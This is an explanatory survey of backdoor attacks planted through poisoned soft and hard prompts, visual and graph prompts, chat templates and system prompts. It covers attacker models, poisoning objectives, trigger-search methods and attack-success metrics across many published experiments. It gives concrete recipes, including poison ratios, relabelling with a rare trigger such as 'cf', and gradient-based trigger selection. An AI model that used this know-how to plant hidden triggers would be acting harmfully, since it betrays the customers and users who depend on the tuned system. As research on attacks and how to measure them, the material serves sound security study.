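# Backdoors planted through prompt-tuning services and prompt contexts

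## Prompt tuning, backdoors and how success is measured

A prompt-tuning service adapts a language model to a customer's task without changing the model itself. The customer supplies a task or some labelled examples, and the provider works out a prompt, a short input added to every text the model processes. The provider then either returns the prompt or runs the model with it. This is cheap because one large model can serve many customers, each with a different prompt. But the customer has to trust someone else with part of the system. Whoever controls the prompt can make the system behave normally until an input contains a chosen signal, the trigger, and then give an answer the attacker picked in advance. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor or trojan, and a prompt that carries one is a poisoned prompt.

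The first attacks on prompts appeared in 2022. Most experiments since then have used text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive or a message is spam, because wrong answers are easy to recognise and count.

### One film review, from text to label

*PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) explains the method with the example review "I would highly recommend this". The base model, the pre-trained model to which the prompt will attach, might be BERT, an early Google language model that was trained to guess missing words but not to sort reviews. A template is a fixed pattern that turns sorting into guessing a missing word by adding "It was" and a blank after the review.

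The model computes a vector *h* for the blank, a list of numbers that encodes what would fit there. It compares *h* with the stored vector *E_w* of every word *w* in its vocabulary:

P(blank = *w*) = softmax(*E_w* · *h*)

The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the softmax function converts the dot products into probabilities that add up to one. A small table called the verbalizer maps "great" to the label "positive" and "terrible" to "negative", so if "great" has the highest probability, the system outputs "positive".

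The words "It was" are a hard prompt, which is a prompt made of ordinary tokens. A person can write a hard prompt, or a program can search the vocabulary for one. *POISONPROMPT* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) gives "The sentiment is" as another example and compares hard prompts with soft prompts. With a hard prompt, the model receives the tokens of the review, then the prompt tokens *p₁* to *p_m*, then the blank. A soft prompt consists of vectors *q₁* to *q_m*, which are inserted after the model has converted each token to a vector and need not match any word.

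Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, gave soft prompts the form that most later work adopts. A review of *n* tokens becomes a matrix with *n* rows. The provider adds *p* rows in front of it, and the model processes the joined matrix as if all of it had come from text. Training changes only those *p* rows, using gradient descent to move each number in the direction that reduces errors. For the largest version of Google's T5 model, a prompt of five rows has 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion in the model itself. At that model size, tuned prompts performed as well as full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tests, but on smaller models they did worse.

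A customer can learn little by inspecting a soft prompt. Lester and his co-authors looked up the vocabulary words nearest to each trained vector and found clusters of similar words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts made little sense as sequences. Hard prompts are made of words, but they can be just as opaque when an automatic search produces them.

### Why a prompt can carry a backdoor

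Lester's group describe a soft prompt as having "its own dedicated parameters", which explains most of the security problem. Once a customer settles on a prompt for a task, the same numbers enter every computation, just as the model's weights do. *TrojLLM* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about hard prompts, describing a fixed prompt as "akin to model parameters". An attacker may therefore be able to hide in a prompt whatever could be hidden in weights.

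The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model. A poisoned prompt does not change the model, so the definition covers it only if the prompt counts as part of the model. That seems the sensible reading when the prompt is fixed.

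The training objective shows how the planting works. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write it in a general form for all methods that train only a small set of parameters φ while the model's weights θ stay fixed:

φ* = argmin over φ of E[ L(f(x; θ, φ), y) + L(f(x′; θ, φ), y_b) ]

Here *x* is an ordinary input with its correct label *y*, *x′* is an input that contains the trigger, *y_b* is the target label the attacker wants, and the loss L is a penalty for wrong answers. The first term is ordinary prompt tuning, and the second trains the prompt to produce the target label when the trigger is present. For film reviews, a dishonest provider could take some negative reviews, insert a rare string such as "cf", relabel them "positive" and train on the mixture. In their main experiments, Du and colleagues added one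 poisoned example for every ten clean ones. Without any change to the verbalizer, the finished prompt then makes the model fill the blank after a scathing review with "great" instead of "terrible" whenever "cf" is present.

The formula does not guarantee that both terms can be small at once. Yao and colleagues name the limited room in a short prompt as the main difficulty, because a second task has to fit into a few tokens without making performance on the first worse.

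Attackers can also plant a backdoor without any training. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack that adds a hidden instruction to every input without changing the model's parameters, by editing the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around each message to a model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) includes a variant that places a malicious instruction and doctored examples inside a system prompt, the standing instructions of an application, on the assumption that neither deployers nor users can see it. These backdoors rely on the model's ability to follow instructions, which has improved a great deal since 2022, whereas those that depend on gradient descent exploit a numerical shortcut.

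### Backdoors, adversarial triggers and prompt injection

A model can have a trigger that nobody planted. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings that would push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text followed. They put a meaningless string in front of a batch of examples and used the model's gradients to estimate which replacement token would most raise the probability of the wrong answer. They repeated this step until the string stopped improving. Adding three unrelated words to the front of positive film reviews cut a small sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, although nobody had planted a backdoor in the classifier. These triggers are called universal because one string works on many inputs, so an attacker can find it once and share it.

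A backdoor and an adversarial weakness have different origins. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) says that a backdoor attacker interferes with training but does not control what happens afterwards, while an adversarial attacker manipulates the inputs and cannot influence training. Replacing a poisoned prompt with a clean one should remove the backdoor, but it does not fix a weakness already in the base model.

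In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared planted triggers with found ones on the same six classification tasks, using RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT. Triggers they had planted in the base model flipped 99.5% of answers on average, while triggers they found without planting flipped 49.9%. Both figures are raised by the way they counted success, which required only one trigger out of a set to work. The victims also retrained the whole model around a hand-written template, so this was not prompt tuning in the strict sense. Still, planting roughly doubled the success rate and made it more predictable, since the success of the found triggers varied widely with the wording of the template.

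Xue and colleagues first search for a trigger that works against a clean prompt, then add tokens to the prompt that make the trigger work better. Part of the resulting success rate therefore comes from the trigger alone and part from the added tokens.

Prompt injection requires no preparation of the system. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack on the way applications combine untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. In the direct version, the user types the malicious instruction; in the indirect version, the attacker leaves it in a web page or document that the model will read. Both versions need the instruction in the input every time, whereas a backdoor is already in place and needs only a trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this contrast for Virtual Prompt Injection, which is a backdoor despite its name.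 The attacker trains a model to answer questions about, for example, a certain politician as if the user had asked for a hostile portrait, even though the input contains no such request.

### Who the attacker may be

Published attacks assume different attackers, and a result for one of them says little about another. The table sets out five positions.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Who puts the trigger into the input |
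|---|---|---|
| Tuning provider | Training data, objective and finished prompt; also the answers, if the provider runs the model | The provider or an accomplice, by submitting text to the customer's system |
| Uploader to a prompt-sharing site | The finished prompt, but not who downloads it | Anyone who knows the trigger and can submit text to a downloader's system |
| Contributor of training data or feedback | A fraction of the examples or ratings; an honest party does the training | The contributor, later, or ordinary users if the trigger is a topic |
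| Supplier of the base model | The model's weights, usually without knowledge of later tasks | Anyone who knows the trigger and can submit text |
| User of a query-only interface (API) | Only the queries | The user |

Whether an attack is worth mounting depends on how the trigger gets into the system's input, shown in the last column. A spammer who knows the trigger can add it to each message, and a seller can add it to fake reviews. If the attacker can't get text into the system, a rare-word backdoor stays inactive. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers that consist of particular tokens from triggers based on meaning, such as any mention of a company. When the trigger is a topic, victims activate the backdoor themselves by asking about the company. However, a common topic activates the backdoor often, whereas NIST's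 definition of a trojan requires a trigger that is rare in normal use, so as not to raise suspicion.

A backdoor is most useful to a provider when the customer runs the prompt elsewhere, since a provider that runs the model could alter the answers directly. Du and colleagues study this case, in which a malicious service provider or group publishes a poisoned prompt for others to download. They assume that the attacker knows the base model, but they vary the training data available to the attacker, which may be the customer's full dataset, other data from the same domain, or only data from a different domain, such as film reviews when the customer wants to detect spam.

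Das and colleagues note that earlier work on outside attackers who contribute data mostly kept poisoned examples to 5% of the training data or less, to avoid notice, while a dishonest builder could poison all of it. Attackers could also use feedback, since Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may collect instructions and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom might be hostile.

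By contrast, the supplier of a base model has plenty of control but little knowledge. Xu and colleagues dealt with this lack of knowledge by tying six rare tokens to six fixed output vectors during pre-training. Whoever later adapted the model would unknowingly attach each vector to one of their own labels.

An API user starts with the least access. This attacker can only send inputs and read outputs (black-box access), while the others often see weights and gradients (white-box access). But the API user Xue and colleagues describe may use the same queries to build a poisoned prompt and then upload it to a sharing site. NIST lists four capabilities for attackers on generative systems: control of training data, control of the model, control of outside resources such as web pages, and query access. It does not list control of the prompt.

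### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and the baseline

Every experiment measures clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the system answers correctly, and it shows how well the backdoor is hidden. If an unpoisoned prompt gets 93% of reviews right and the poisoned one gets 92%, a customer who tests on ordinary reviews will notice nothing. ASR is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's answer.

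In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants a model to label reviews "positive" and adds the trigger to 100 negative ones. The model labels 97 of them positive, so the ASR is 97%. When the same model gets the same 100 reviews, trigger included, with a prompt that has no backdoor, it still labels 7 of them positive, because classifiers make mistakes and a stray token can confuse them. The backdoor therefore accounts for 90 of the 97 percentage points.

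The score also depends on using only negative reviews, 100 in this case. If the test included another 100 reviews that were positive, and the system correctly classified them all as positive, the score would rise to 98.5% with no change in the attack. *BITE* (2022) therefore counts only test inputs whose true label differs from the target.

Shen and colleagues turned the subtraction into a measure, the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

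ASRD = | ASR(poisoned model, triggered inputs) − ASR(clean model, triggered inputs) |

They had reason to, because in their experiments, which retrained the whole of BERT, some well-known attacks scored almost as well against a model with no backdoor. The table gives three of their results and two for poisoned soft prompts on RoBERTa. The first four rows use SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. The fifth uses RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

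| Study | Trigger and task | ASR, no backdoor | ASR, backdoor | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Rare word, SST-2 | 8.92% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Shen and colleagues | Sentence structure, SST-2 | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.7 |
| Shen and colleagues | Biblical style, SST-2 | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.7 |
| Du and colleagues | Rare word, SST-2 | 6.54% | 100% | 93.5 |
| Du and colleagues | Rare word, RTE | 43.83% | 99.31% | 55.5 |

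Rewriting a review in biblical style can make it so unlike the training data that the classifier can't label it reliably. It can also change the review's meaning, so that a label counted as wrong is actually correct. The RTE baseline is high because the clean prompt got only 62.81% of those two-way questions right, so many of the apparent attack successes are ordinary errors.

A backdoor can be effective even when the difference is small. In biblical style, a clean model already gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time, so the backdoor could add only about 20 points, and it added nearly 15. The difference does show how much removing the backdoor would help a defender, which in this case is only a little.

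Triggers that are found rather than planted need a different baseline, because there is no poisoned model to compare with a clean one. Xu and colleagues used random words as theirs. On film reviews, sets of five random words flipped 33.0% of the answers that had been correct, compared with 57.8% and 62.6% for the two sets of five-word triggers found by their search. Random words were therefore more than half as effective as the triggers from the search.

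## Experiments with a dishonest provider and plentiful training data

The simplest attack is ordinary prompt tuning on a mixture of clean examples and relabelled examples that contain a trigger. Du and colleagues tested this design in 2022 and called it PPT, for poisoned prompt tuning. Their main experiments give the attacker the customer's full training set and white-box access to the base model. They envisioned an attacker uploading a poisoned prompt to GitHub, which is realistic because OpenPrompt, a software toolkit from Tsinghua University, lets users load prompts that third parties have trained.

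### Training a poisoned prompt

The provider chooses a trigger word Δ and a target label *t*, then copies some examples from the clean dataset *D_clean* whose true label is not *t*. The provider inserts Δ into each copy and changes its label to *t*. These copies form *D_poison*, whose size is the poison ratio λ times the size of *D_clean*. Du and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.1. The originals stay in the training data. If the trigger is "cf" and the target label is "positive", the same scathing review therefore appears twice, once labeled "negative" and once with "cf" in front and labeled "positive". Only "cf" distinguishes the two inputs, so training must make the answer depend on it to fit both labels.

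Du and colleagues write the two-part objective as

θ_p = argmin over θ of { E over D_clean [ L(f(x, p, θ), y) ] + E over D_poison [ I( f(x ⊕ Δ, p, θ) ≠ t ) ] }

*p* is the soft prompt, and θ is the set of numbers in it, the only values that training can change. The function *f* is the complete system, from the template through the frozen base model to the verbalizer, and returns a label for the input *x*. L is again the penalty for a wrong answer, E is an average over a dataset, and *x* ⊕ Δ is the input with the trigger inserted. I(...) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the poison term is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails.

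Gradient descent can't work on that share directly, because a tiny change to the prompt usually flips no label, which leaves the share unchanged and gives no direction to move in. Du and colleagues describe the actual procedure as supervised learning on the combined dataset, which presumably means that triggered examples get the same smooth penalty L as the others. The weighting would then also differ from the formula, which gives the two averages equal weight, because only one example in eleven in the combined dataset carries the trigger.

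A prompt can do this through the base model, even though it is the same for every input and cannot contain a decision about any particular review. At each layer, the model updates the vector at every position with information from the other positions, including those of the prompt and the trigger. Training can therefore find prompt vectors that only set up the task when the review is ordinary, but push the vector at the blank towards "great" when the review contains "cf".

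The experiments used the base-size versions of BERT, RoBERTa and Google's T5, with 20 soft tokens at the start of the input and "cf" at the start of the text. The table gives some of the results. Enron is a dataset for detecting spam, and QNLI is one for judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Base model | Task | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, poisoned prompt | ASR, clean prompt | ASR, poisoned prompt |
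|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 93.11% | 92.08% | 6.54% | 100% |
| BERT | SST-2 | 90.71% | 90.48% | 10.51% | 100% |
| T5 | SST-2 | 93.57% | 93.57% | 9.34% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | Enron | 98.70% | 98.65% | 3.53% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | QNLI | 86.05% | 86.53% | 12.21% | 99.92% |
| T5 | QNLI | 92.53% | 81.36% | 10.10% | 100% |
| T5 | RTE | 76.53% | 70.76% | 23.29% | 100% |

Across eight datasets and three base models, every poisoned prompt had an attack success rate of at least 99.19%. Clean accuracy usually fell very little. On SST-2, RoBERTa correctly classified nine fewer of the 872 test sentences.

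T5 on QNLI is the clear exception, with about 610 more wrong answers among 5,463 questions. Du and colleagues guess that T5 is more fragile on tasks with pairs of sentences, but they did not test this. Even a loss of 11 points might go unnoticed, because a customer who has outsourced the tuning sees only the 81.36% accuracy and has no clean prompt to compare it with.

The choice and position of the trigger hardly mattered. With T5 on SST-2, the ASR was 100% whether "cf" was at the start, at the end or at a random place in the sentence, and four other rare strings gave ASRs between 99.06% and 99.76%. The researchers also planted up to five backdoors in one prompt, each targeting a different grade in SST-5, a version of the film-review task with five grades from very negative to very positive. With all five, the average ASR was above 99% on every base model. The added backdoors did no damage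 to BERT's performance on the original task, but T5's clean accuracy fell from 55.11% to 41.99%. Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the original task was unharmed.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

A ratio of 10% means about 6,000 poisoned examples in SST-2, far more than the attack needs. Du and colleagues still got a high ASR at a ratio of 0.5%, or about 300 examples. With about 180 poisoned examples and a 20-token prompt, the ASR varied by base model: 99.2% for T5, 86.4% for BERT and only 21.3% for RoBERTa. With about 60, it was below 20% for all three, not far above the rate for a clean prompt.

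Longer prompts helped in some of these marginal cases. With about 120 poisoned examples, increasing the prompt from 20 to 50 tokens raised RoBERTa's ASR from 11.4% to 81.5%. But with the 50-token prompt and 50% more poisoned examples, ASR was only 69.6%, so results near the threshold probably depend a good deal on chance. Prompt length no longer limits the attack when poisoned examples are plentiful. At the usual 10% poisoning rate, a single-token prompt reached an ASR of 99%.

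These tests varied the ratio on only one dataset, so they cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data independently while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, and found that the absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. Those attackers trained the model rather than a prompt, but if prompts behave the same way, the relevant figure from PPT is 300 examples, not 0.5%. A dishonest provider with a large dataset can make that many in seconds, but one with 16 examples per class has far too few to start from.

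### When the provider lacks the customer's data

Du and colleagues also trained poisoned prompts on one dataset and tested them on another, as would happen if a customer downloaded a prompt from a stranger. The table shows the results for RoBERTa and T5. The first four rows pair datasets for the same kind of task, and the last three apply a prompt trained on film reviews to spam and abusive tweets. Every task has two possible answers.

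| Training data → test data | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa ASR | T5 accuracy | T5 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB (film reviews) | 83.6% | 31.1% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Twitter → OffensEval (abuse) | 80.3% | 100% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Enron → Lingspam (spam) | 54.0% | 99.2% | 75.7% | 100% |
| QNLI → RTE (sentence pairs) | 54.2% | 89.7% | 53.1% | 100% |
| SST-2 → Enron | 70.3% | 98.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
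| SST-2 → Lingspam | 18.1% | 97.9% | 19.1% | 100% |
| SST-2 → Twitter | 30.9% | 99.8% | 33.3% | 100% |

The researchers say the backdoor survives because it links only the trigger, "cf", to the target word, and so works in any meaningful text. The ASR figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the researchers report no ASR for a clean prompt in these transfers, and a prompt that gave the target label to almost every input would score just as high. Such a bias is quite possible, given accuracies of 18% and 31% on a two-way choice. This hardly matters in practice, because users would not keep a spam filter that is wrong about 80% of the time.

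The pairs with usable accuracy are more informative, but their results vary. The backdoor in the abuse-detection prompt transferred intact on both models. The backdoor in the film-review prompt transferred intact on T5 but mostly failed on RoBERTa, and BERT fell in between with an ASR of 73.1%. IMDB contains whole reviews and SST-2 mostly single sentences, so one "cf" may have less effect in a long text. Whatever the reason, an attacker who publishes a prompt for unknown users can't rely on the near-perfect scores from the main experiments.

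### Choosing the trigger together with the prompt

Du and colleagues picked a rare word as the trigger and trained the prompt to respond to it. This is more difficult with a hard prompt of only a few tokens, so the PoisonPrompt attack of Yao and colleagues searches for a trigger word that suits the prompt while training the prompt to respond to that word.

They also make the attack easier by choosing target tokens to which the base model already assigns a high probability. Before training, they look up the model's most likely words for the blank, remove the genuine label words and use the most likely of the rest as target tokens. They poison 5% of the training examples.

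The search consists of two problems, one nested inside the other. With τ for the trigger and *p* for the prompt, they amount to

τ* = argmin over τ of L_b(τ, p*(τ)), where p*(τ) = argmin over p of L_p(p, τ)

The inner problem is prompt tuning, which means finding the prompt with the lowest loss L_p on the mixture of clean and poisoned examples for a given trigger. The outer problem is to find the trigger with the lowest backdoor loss L_b, which is small when the model fills the blank in triggered inputs with a target token. The problems are nested because each trigger has to be judged with the prompt that results from training on it. An exact solution would require training a new prompt for every candidate trigger. Yao and colleagues instead alternate between adjusting the prompt for a while and improving the trigger.

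Improving the trigger is awkward because it is a word, and a word cannot move a little in the right direction as a trained vector can. Yao and colleagues get around this with the gradient method that Wallace's group had used to find adversarial triggers. They compute the gradient *g* of the target tokens' log-probability with respect to the trigger's vector. If *e(w)* is the vector of a word *w*, replacing the current trigger word *w₀* with *w* changes the log-probability by roughly

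(e(w) − e(w₀)) · g

Since *e(w₀)* · *g* is the same for every candidate, the vocabulary can be ranked by *e(w)* · *g* alone. For example, if the vectors had only two numbers and *g* were (2, −1), a word at (1.5, −1) would score 4, one at (1, 0) would score 2 and one at (0.5, 1) would score 0. One gradient calculation and one dot product per word replace tens of thousands of trial runs.

The ranking only provides a shortlist, because the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large change. The researchers therefore insert each shortlisted word into real examples and keep the one with the highest ASR. Their formula for this step refers to the test set, so if the final scores come from the same examples, they are somewhat too high.

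They tested the method on BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, with six datasets. The hard prompts had four tokens, selected automatically by AutoPrompt, and the soft prompts had between 10 and 32. ASR was above 90% throughout, but accuracy on clean inputs differed greatly between the two kinds of prompt. With BERT, the soft prompt classified 90.71% of clean SST-2 sentences correctly and the hard prompt 76.14%, and both had an ASR of 100%. On MNLI, a three-way task in which the model judges whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open, BERT's clean accuracy was 77.02% with the soft prompt and 40.75% with the hard one. The other two models reached only 42.75% and 46.54% on MNLI with hard prompts.

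Guessing would give about 33% on that task, so these hard prompts barely work. Yao and colleagues report that poisoning lowered accuracy by less than 10% in every case, so AutoPrompt's four tokens were evidently poor at the task to begin with. The researchers take the high ASR of these prompts as a sign that the backdoor is exceptionally robust. A simpler explanation is that a model that performs its task poorly is easy to steer towards other outputs. They don't report the ASR for clean prompts, which would have been useful because the model already favoured the target tokens.

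### Images, object detectors and graphs

The same design also applies to images. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, studied a service that returns a visual prompt, a frame 30 pixels wide that the customer lays over every picture before an unchanged image model classifies it. The provider trains the frame's pixel values. Their attack, BadVisualPrompt, poisons 5% of the training pictures with a small black-and-white patch in the bottom right corner. It uses the same two-part objective as PPT, with an adjustable weight on the poison term.

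On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the backdoor barely changed the clean accuracy of the image-and-text model CLIP (92.94% before, 92.95% after) but raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 9.93% to 99.99%. For ResNet-50, an older image classifier, clean accuracy went from 54.99% to 54.75% and ASR rose from 9.33% to 99.94%.

Unlike in Du's text experiments, the position of the trigger mattered a great deal. When Huang and colleagues moved a patch from 26 to 54 pixels away from the frame, ASR dropped from 84.08% to 17.76%. Raising the weight on the poison term increased ASR but reduced clean accuracy. Optimising the patch and the frame in alternation, much as PoisonPrompt does with words, worked better. For BiT-M, another image classifier, this gave an ASR of 96.40% with a patch in the centre of the picture. With a clean frame, the optimised patch still had an ASR of 27.35%,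 compared with 10.56% for the fixed patch in the corner, so it worked partly as an ordinary adversarial trigger.

Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, attacked detectors that receive a picture and a list of names, such as "car" and "bus", and must draw a box around each matching object. Their attack, TrAP, jointly trains prompt vectors for the detector's image and text parts and the pattern of a patch placed on the object. The patch is a tenth of the object's height and width, but training starts with one twice as large because small patches give too weak a signal to learn from at first. Training changes about 200,000 numbers in all.

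The detector Grounding DINO gave the attacker's label to between 75% and 100% of triggered objects across six datasets. On the Vehicles dataset the figure was 79%, compared with 64% when only the image prompts were trainable and 8% when only the text prompts were. For a second detector, GLIP, the range was 84% to 100%.

Raj and Arora count a mislabelling attack as successful if its ASR is above 50% and the poisoned detector does better on clean pictures than the untuned detector. The second condition is lenient, since customers pay for tuning to get an improvement. On Vehicles, mean average precision, the standard score for detectors, was 61.5 without tuning and 64.87 with the poisoned prompts, but honest tuning of the text prompts alone reached 66.8.

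The researchers also show that ASR can mislead. In a second attack, the trigger was supposed to make objects vanish from the detector's output. Text-only prompts had a perfect ASR on Vehicles, but precision for the target class was 78.57 both with and without the trigger, so the trigger had no effect. With TrAP, the trigger reduced precision from 83.47 to 6.83. When the researchers replaced "Bus" with "A Bus" in the list, the ASR of the mislabelling attack on Vehicles dropped from 79% to 4%. They suspect that the prompts had overfitted to the exact name, and that training with several wordings would fix this.

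Graph neural networks can also be given prompts. Such a network might sort scientific papers by subject, using the citations between them. A graph prompt is a small cluster of trained nodes that the provider attaches to the neighbourhood of each node to be classified. Graph triggers usually have this form too, so in *Krait*, Song, Singh and Palanisamy (2024) disguise the trigger as another prompt. They choose which nodes to poison before training, preferring those whose neighbours mostly have a different label. They also add a loss term that pulls poisoned nodes towards the centre of the target class.

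The attack succeeded with between 0.15% and 2% of the training nodes poisoned. In the smallest successful case, two poisoned nodes gave an ASR of 100% for turning one class into another, and 22 nodes gave the same ASR for turning every class into a single target. In the transfer from a physics graph to one of computer products, selected nodes gave a lower ASR (43.24%) than randomly chosen ones (53.51%), and the ASR reached 99.46% only with the extra loss term.

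When one trigger had to send each class to a different wrong class, the full method succeeded only 6.67% to 31.89% of the time. Song and colleagues attribute this to using a single trigger for all the pairs. This fits with PPT's five successful backdoors, which each had their own trigger. A prompt can apparently learn several triggers that each lead to a fixed answer, but a rule that also depends on the input's true class is much harder to learn.

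### From small classifiers to chat models

These experiments show that a prompt can hold a backdoor, that freezing the model's weights does not prevent this, and that good results on ordinary inputs are weak evidence that a prompt is safe. It is less clear how far these findings apply to current chat models. The two text studies tested no chat models, and their largest language model had 7 billion parameters. Classification is also an easy target, because the attacker only has to change which of a few words is most likely at one position, whereas a chat model may write several pages. A soft prompt is also usable only by someone who can feed vectors into the model, which anyone can do when the weights are public but not through a hosted service that accepts only text.

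The closest thing to a retest on a newer model gave much weaker results. In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) attacked OPT-1.3B, a text-generating model from Meta, on SST-2. The attack success rate was 39.93% with prompt tuning, 36.85% with prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer, and 13.64% with P-tuning, another soft-prompt method. The same attack reached 99.89% when it could change all the model's weights. They argue that when only a few parameters are trained, the model learns the main task and ignores the trigger as irrelevant.

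Their attacker was more constrained than a dishonest provider would be. To fool anyone inspecting the data, Zhao and colleagues left all labels correct and added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the target class. The model can then predict each label from the rest of the text, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. A provider whose customer never sees the training data can change the labels. The learning rate may also have played a part. The paper gives 0.00002 for its classification models, whereas PPT used 0.3. If the lower rate also applied to the soft prompts, they can hardly have changed during training. However, clean accuracy with prompt tuning was high, at 92.20%, which counts against this explanation.

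Changing the labels did not fully remove the difficulty. With false labels, LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights, reached an ASR of 60.84% on SST-2, compared with 100% when all weights were trainable. But a shortage of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, because PPT succeeded with a single token. Zhao and colleagues also raised ASR from 39.93% to 88.01%, with clean accuracy at 92.37%, by first planting the backdoor in a small BERT model and then training the soft prompt on OPT to imitate BERT's outputs and internal vectors. The soft prompt therefore had enough capacity for the backdoor, but ordinary training on correctly labelled data had failed to produce it.

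Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) give direct evidence in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* that a trained vector can take control of a frozen chat model. They trained one on only ten examples to make Vicuna-7B reply with a sentence of their choosing, and the model did so word for word on 999 of 1,000 test inputs. With a different vector, Llama 2 answered 99 of 100 questions in the style of a pirate.

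In this attack, however, the vector is the trigger. Yang and colleagues store it in the model's table of word vectors under a rare token, and it has no effect until that token appears. A poisoned prompt has a harder task, because it is present in every conversation and must stay harmless in those without the trigger. The experiment shows that a single vector can dictate a chat model's reply, but not that it can be present in every conversation and do so only when a separate trigger appears.

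Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2024) note in *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* that there is less research on longer outputs. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack on prefix-tuning for summarising and completing text, in which poisoning 1% to 10% of the data was enough for a lasting effect. The models were T5-small and GPT-2, both very small by present standards. In *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, Jiang et al. (2023) report success after poisoning as little as 1% of the tuning data.

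Nobody seems to have published a rerun of PPT or PoisonPrompt on a chat model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent figure comes from *P2P* (2025), a paper about a defence. *P2P* reports that, before the defence, a standard backdoor attack on Qwen-3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had an ASR of 99.78% on SST-2 with a clean accuracy of 94.56%, though the attackers apparently trained weights and not a prompt. Newer models are therefore not immune to this kind of trigger. Running PPT's recipe, false labels included, on a current open-weight chat model would be an inexpensive way to test whether a soft prompt alone could plant it.

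## Experiments with a dishonest provider and a few examples per class

Du and colleagues needed about 300 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, but many prompt-tuning customers have far less data. Few-shot experiments usually use 16 labelled examples per class for training and another 16 for validation, so on a two-way task such as SST-2, the provider trains on 32 examples. Researchers have built two attacks for this setting, BadPrompt in 2022 and TrojFSP in 2023–24.

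### Why small datasets make the attack harder

Suppose a provider has 16 positive and 16 negative reviews and wants the trigger to produce the label "positive". The provider copies eight negative reviews, adds the trigger and labels the copies "positive". The training set now has 24 positive examples and 16 negative ones, so the tuned prompt favours "positive" even when the trigger is absent. *TrojFSP* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2024) calls this the poisoned imbalance issue. The obvious remedy is to give the poisoned examples less weight in the training loss, but with a weight of 0.1 the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 was only 35.39%.

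The other difficulty is overfitting, where the prompt fits its training examples well and new ones badly. A soft prompt of 20 tokens for RoBERTa-large consists of 20,480 numbers, and the provider has only a few dozen examples to set them with. When Zheng's group trained a poisoned prompt of this size, the loss was 50% to 85% higher on test data than on training data. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-Shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, also treat overfitting as the main obstacle. Their attack fine-tunes the model itself, and they avoid overfitting by hiding barely perceptible changes in every training example, so that the model learns the trigger and the ordinary task together.

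Zheng's simplest attack has both problems, since it trains all 20 tokens on the imbalanced data. Its clean accuracy on SST-2 was 56.5%, compared with 78.1% for a clean prompt, and its ASR was 94.1%. That ASR may be weak evidence that the trigger works. About half of the SST-2 test sentences are positive and half are negative, so if the prompt classified every positive sentence correctly, it got only 13% of the negative ones right and labelled the other 87% "positive" without any trigger. The real bias was probably smaller, because the prompt must have got some positive sentences wrong too, but such a bias is always a possible explanation for a high ASR combined with poor clean accuracy.

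### BadPrompt's search for triggers

A rare string such as "cf" starts with no link to the target label, so training has to create one. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes this easier by building triggers from words that the model already associates with that label.

The provider first trains a clean model on the customer's examples. It then draws random combinations of a few words from each training example of the target class and feeds each combination to the clean model on its own. The combinations with the highest probability of the target label become candidates. For SST-2, with "positive" as the target, the candidates included "fascinating thriller old" and "extraordinary debut koury".

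Some candidates also resemble negative reviews in the model's internal vectors. Training on these could lead the model to label ordinary negative reviews "positive", so Cai and colleagues measure the resemblance for each candidate *i*:

γ_i = cos( h_i , average of h_j over all non-target examples )

Here *h_i* is the vector that the clean model computes for the candidate, and *h_j* is its vector for example *j*. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The provider keeps the candidates with the lowest values (20 in the main experiments).

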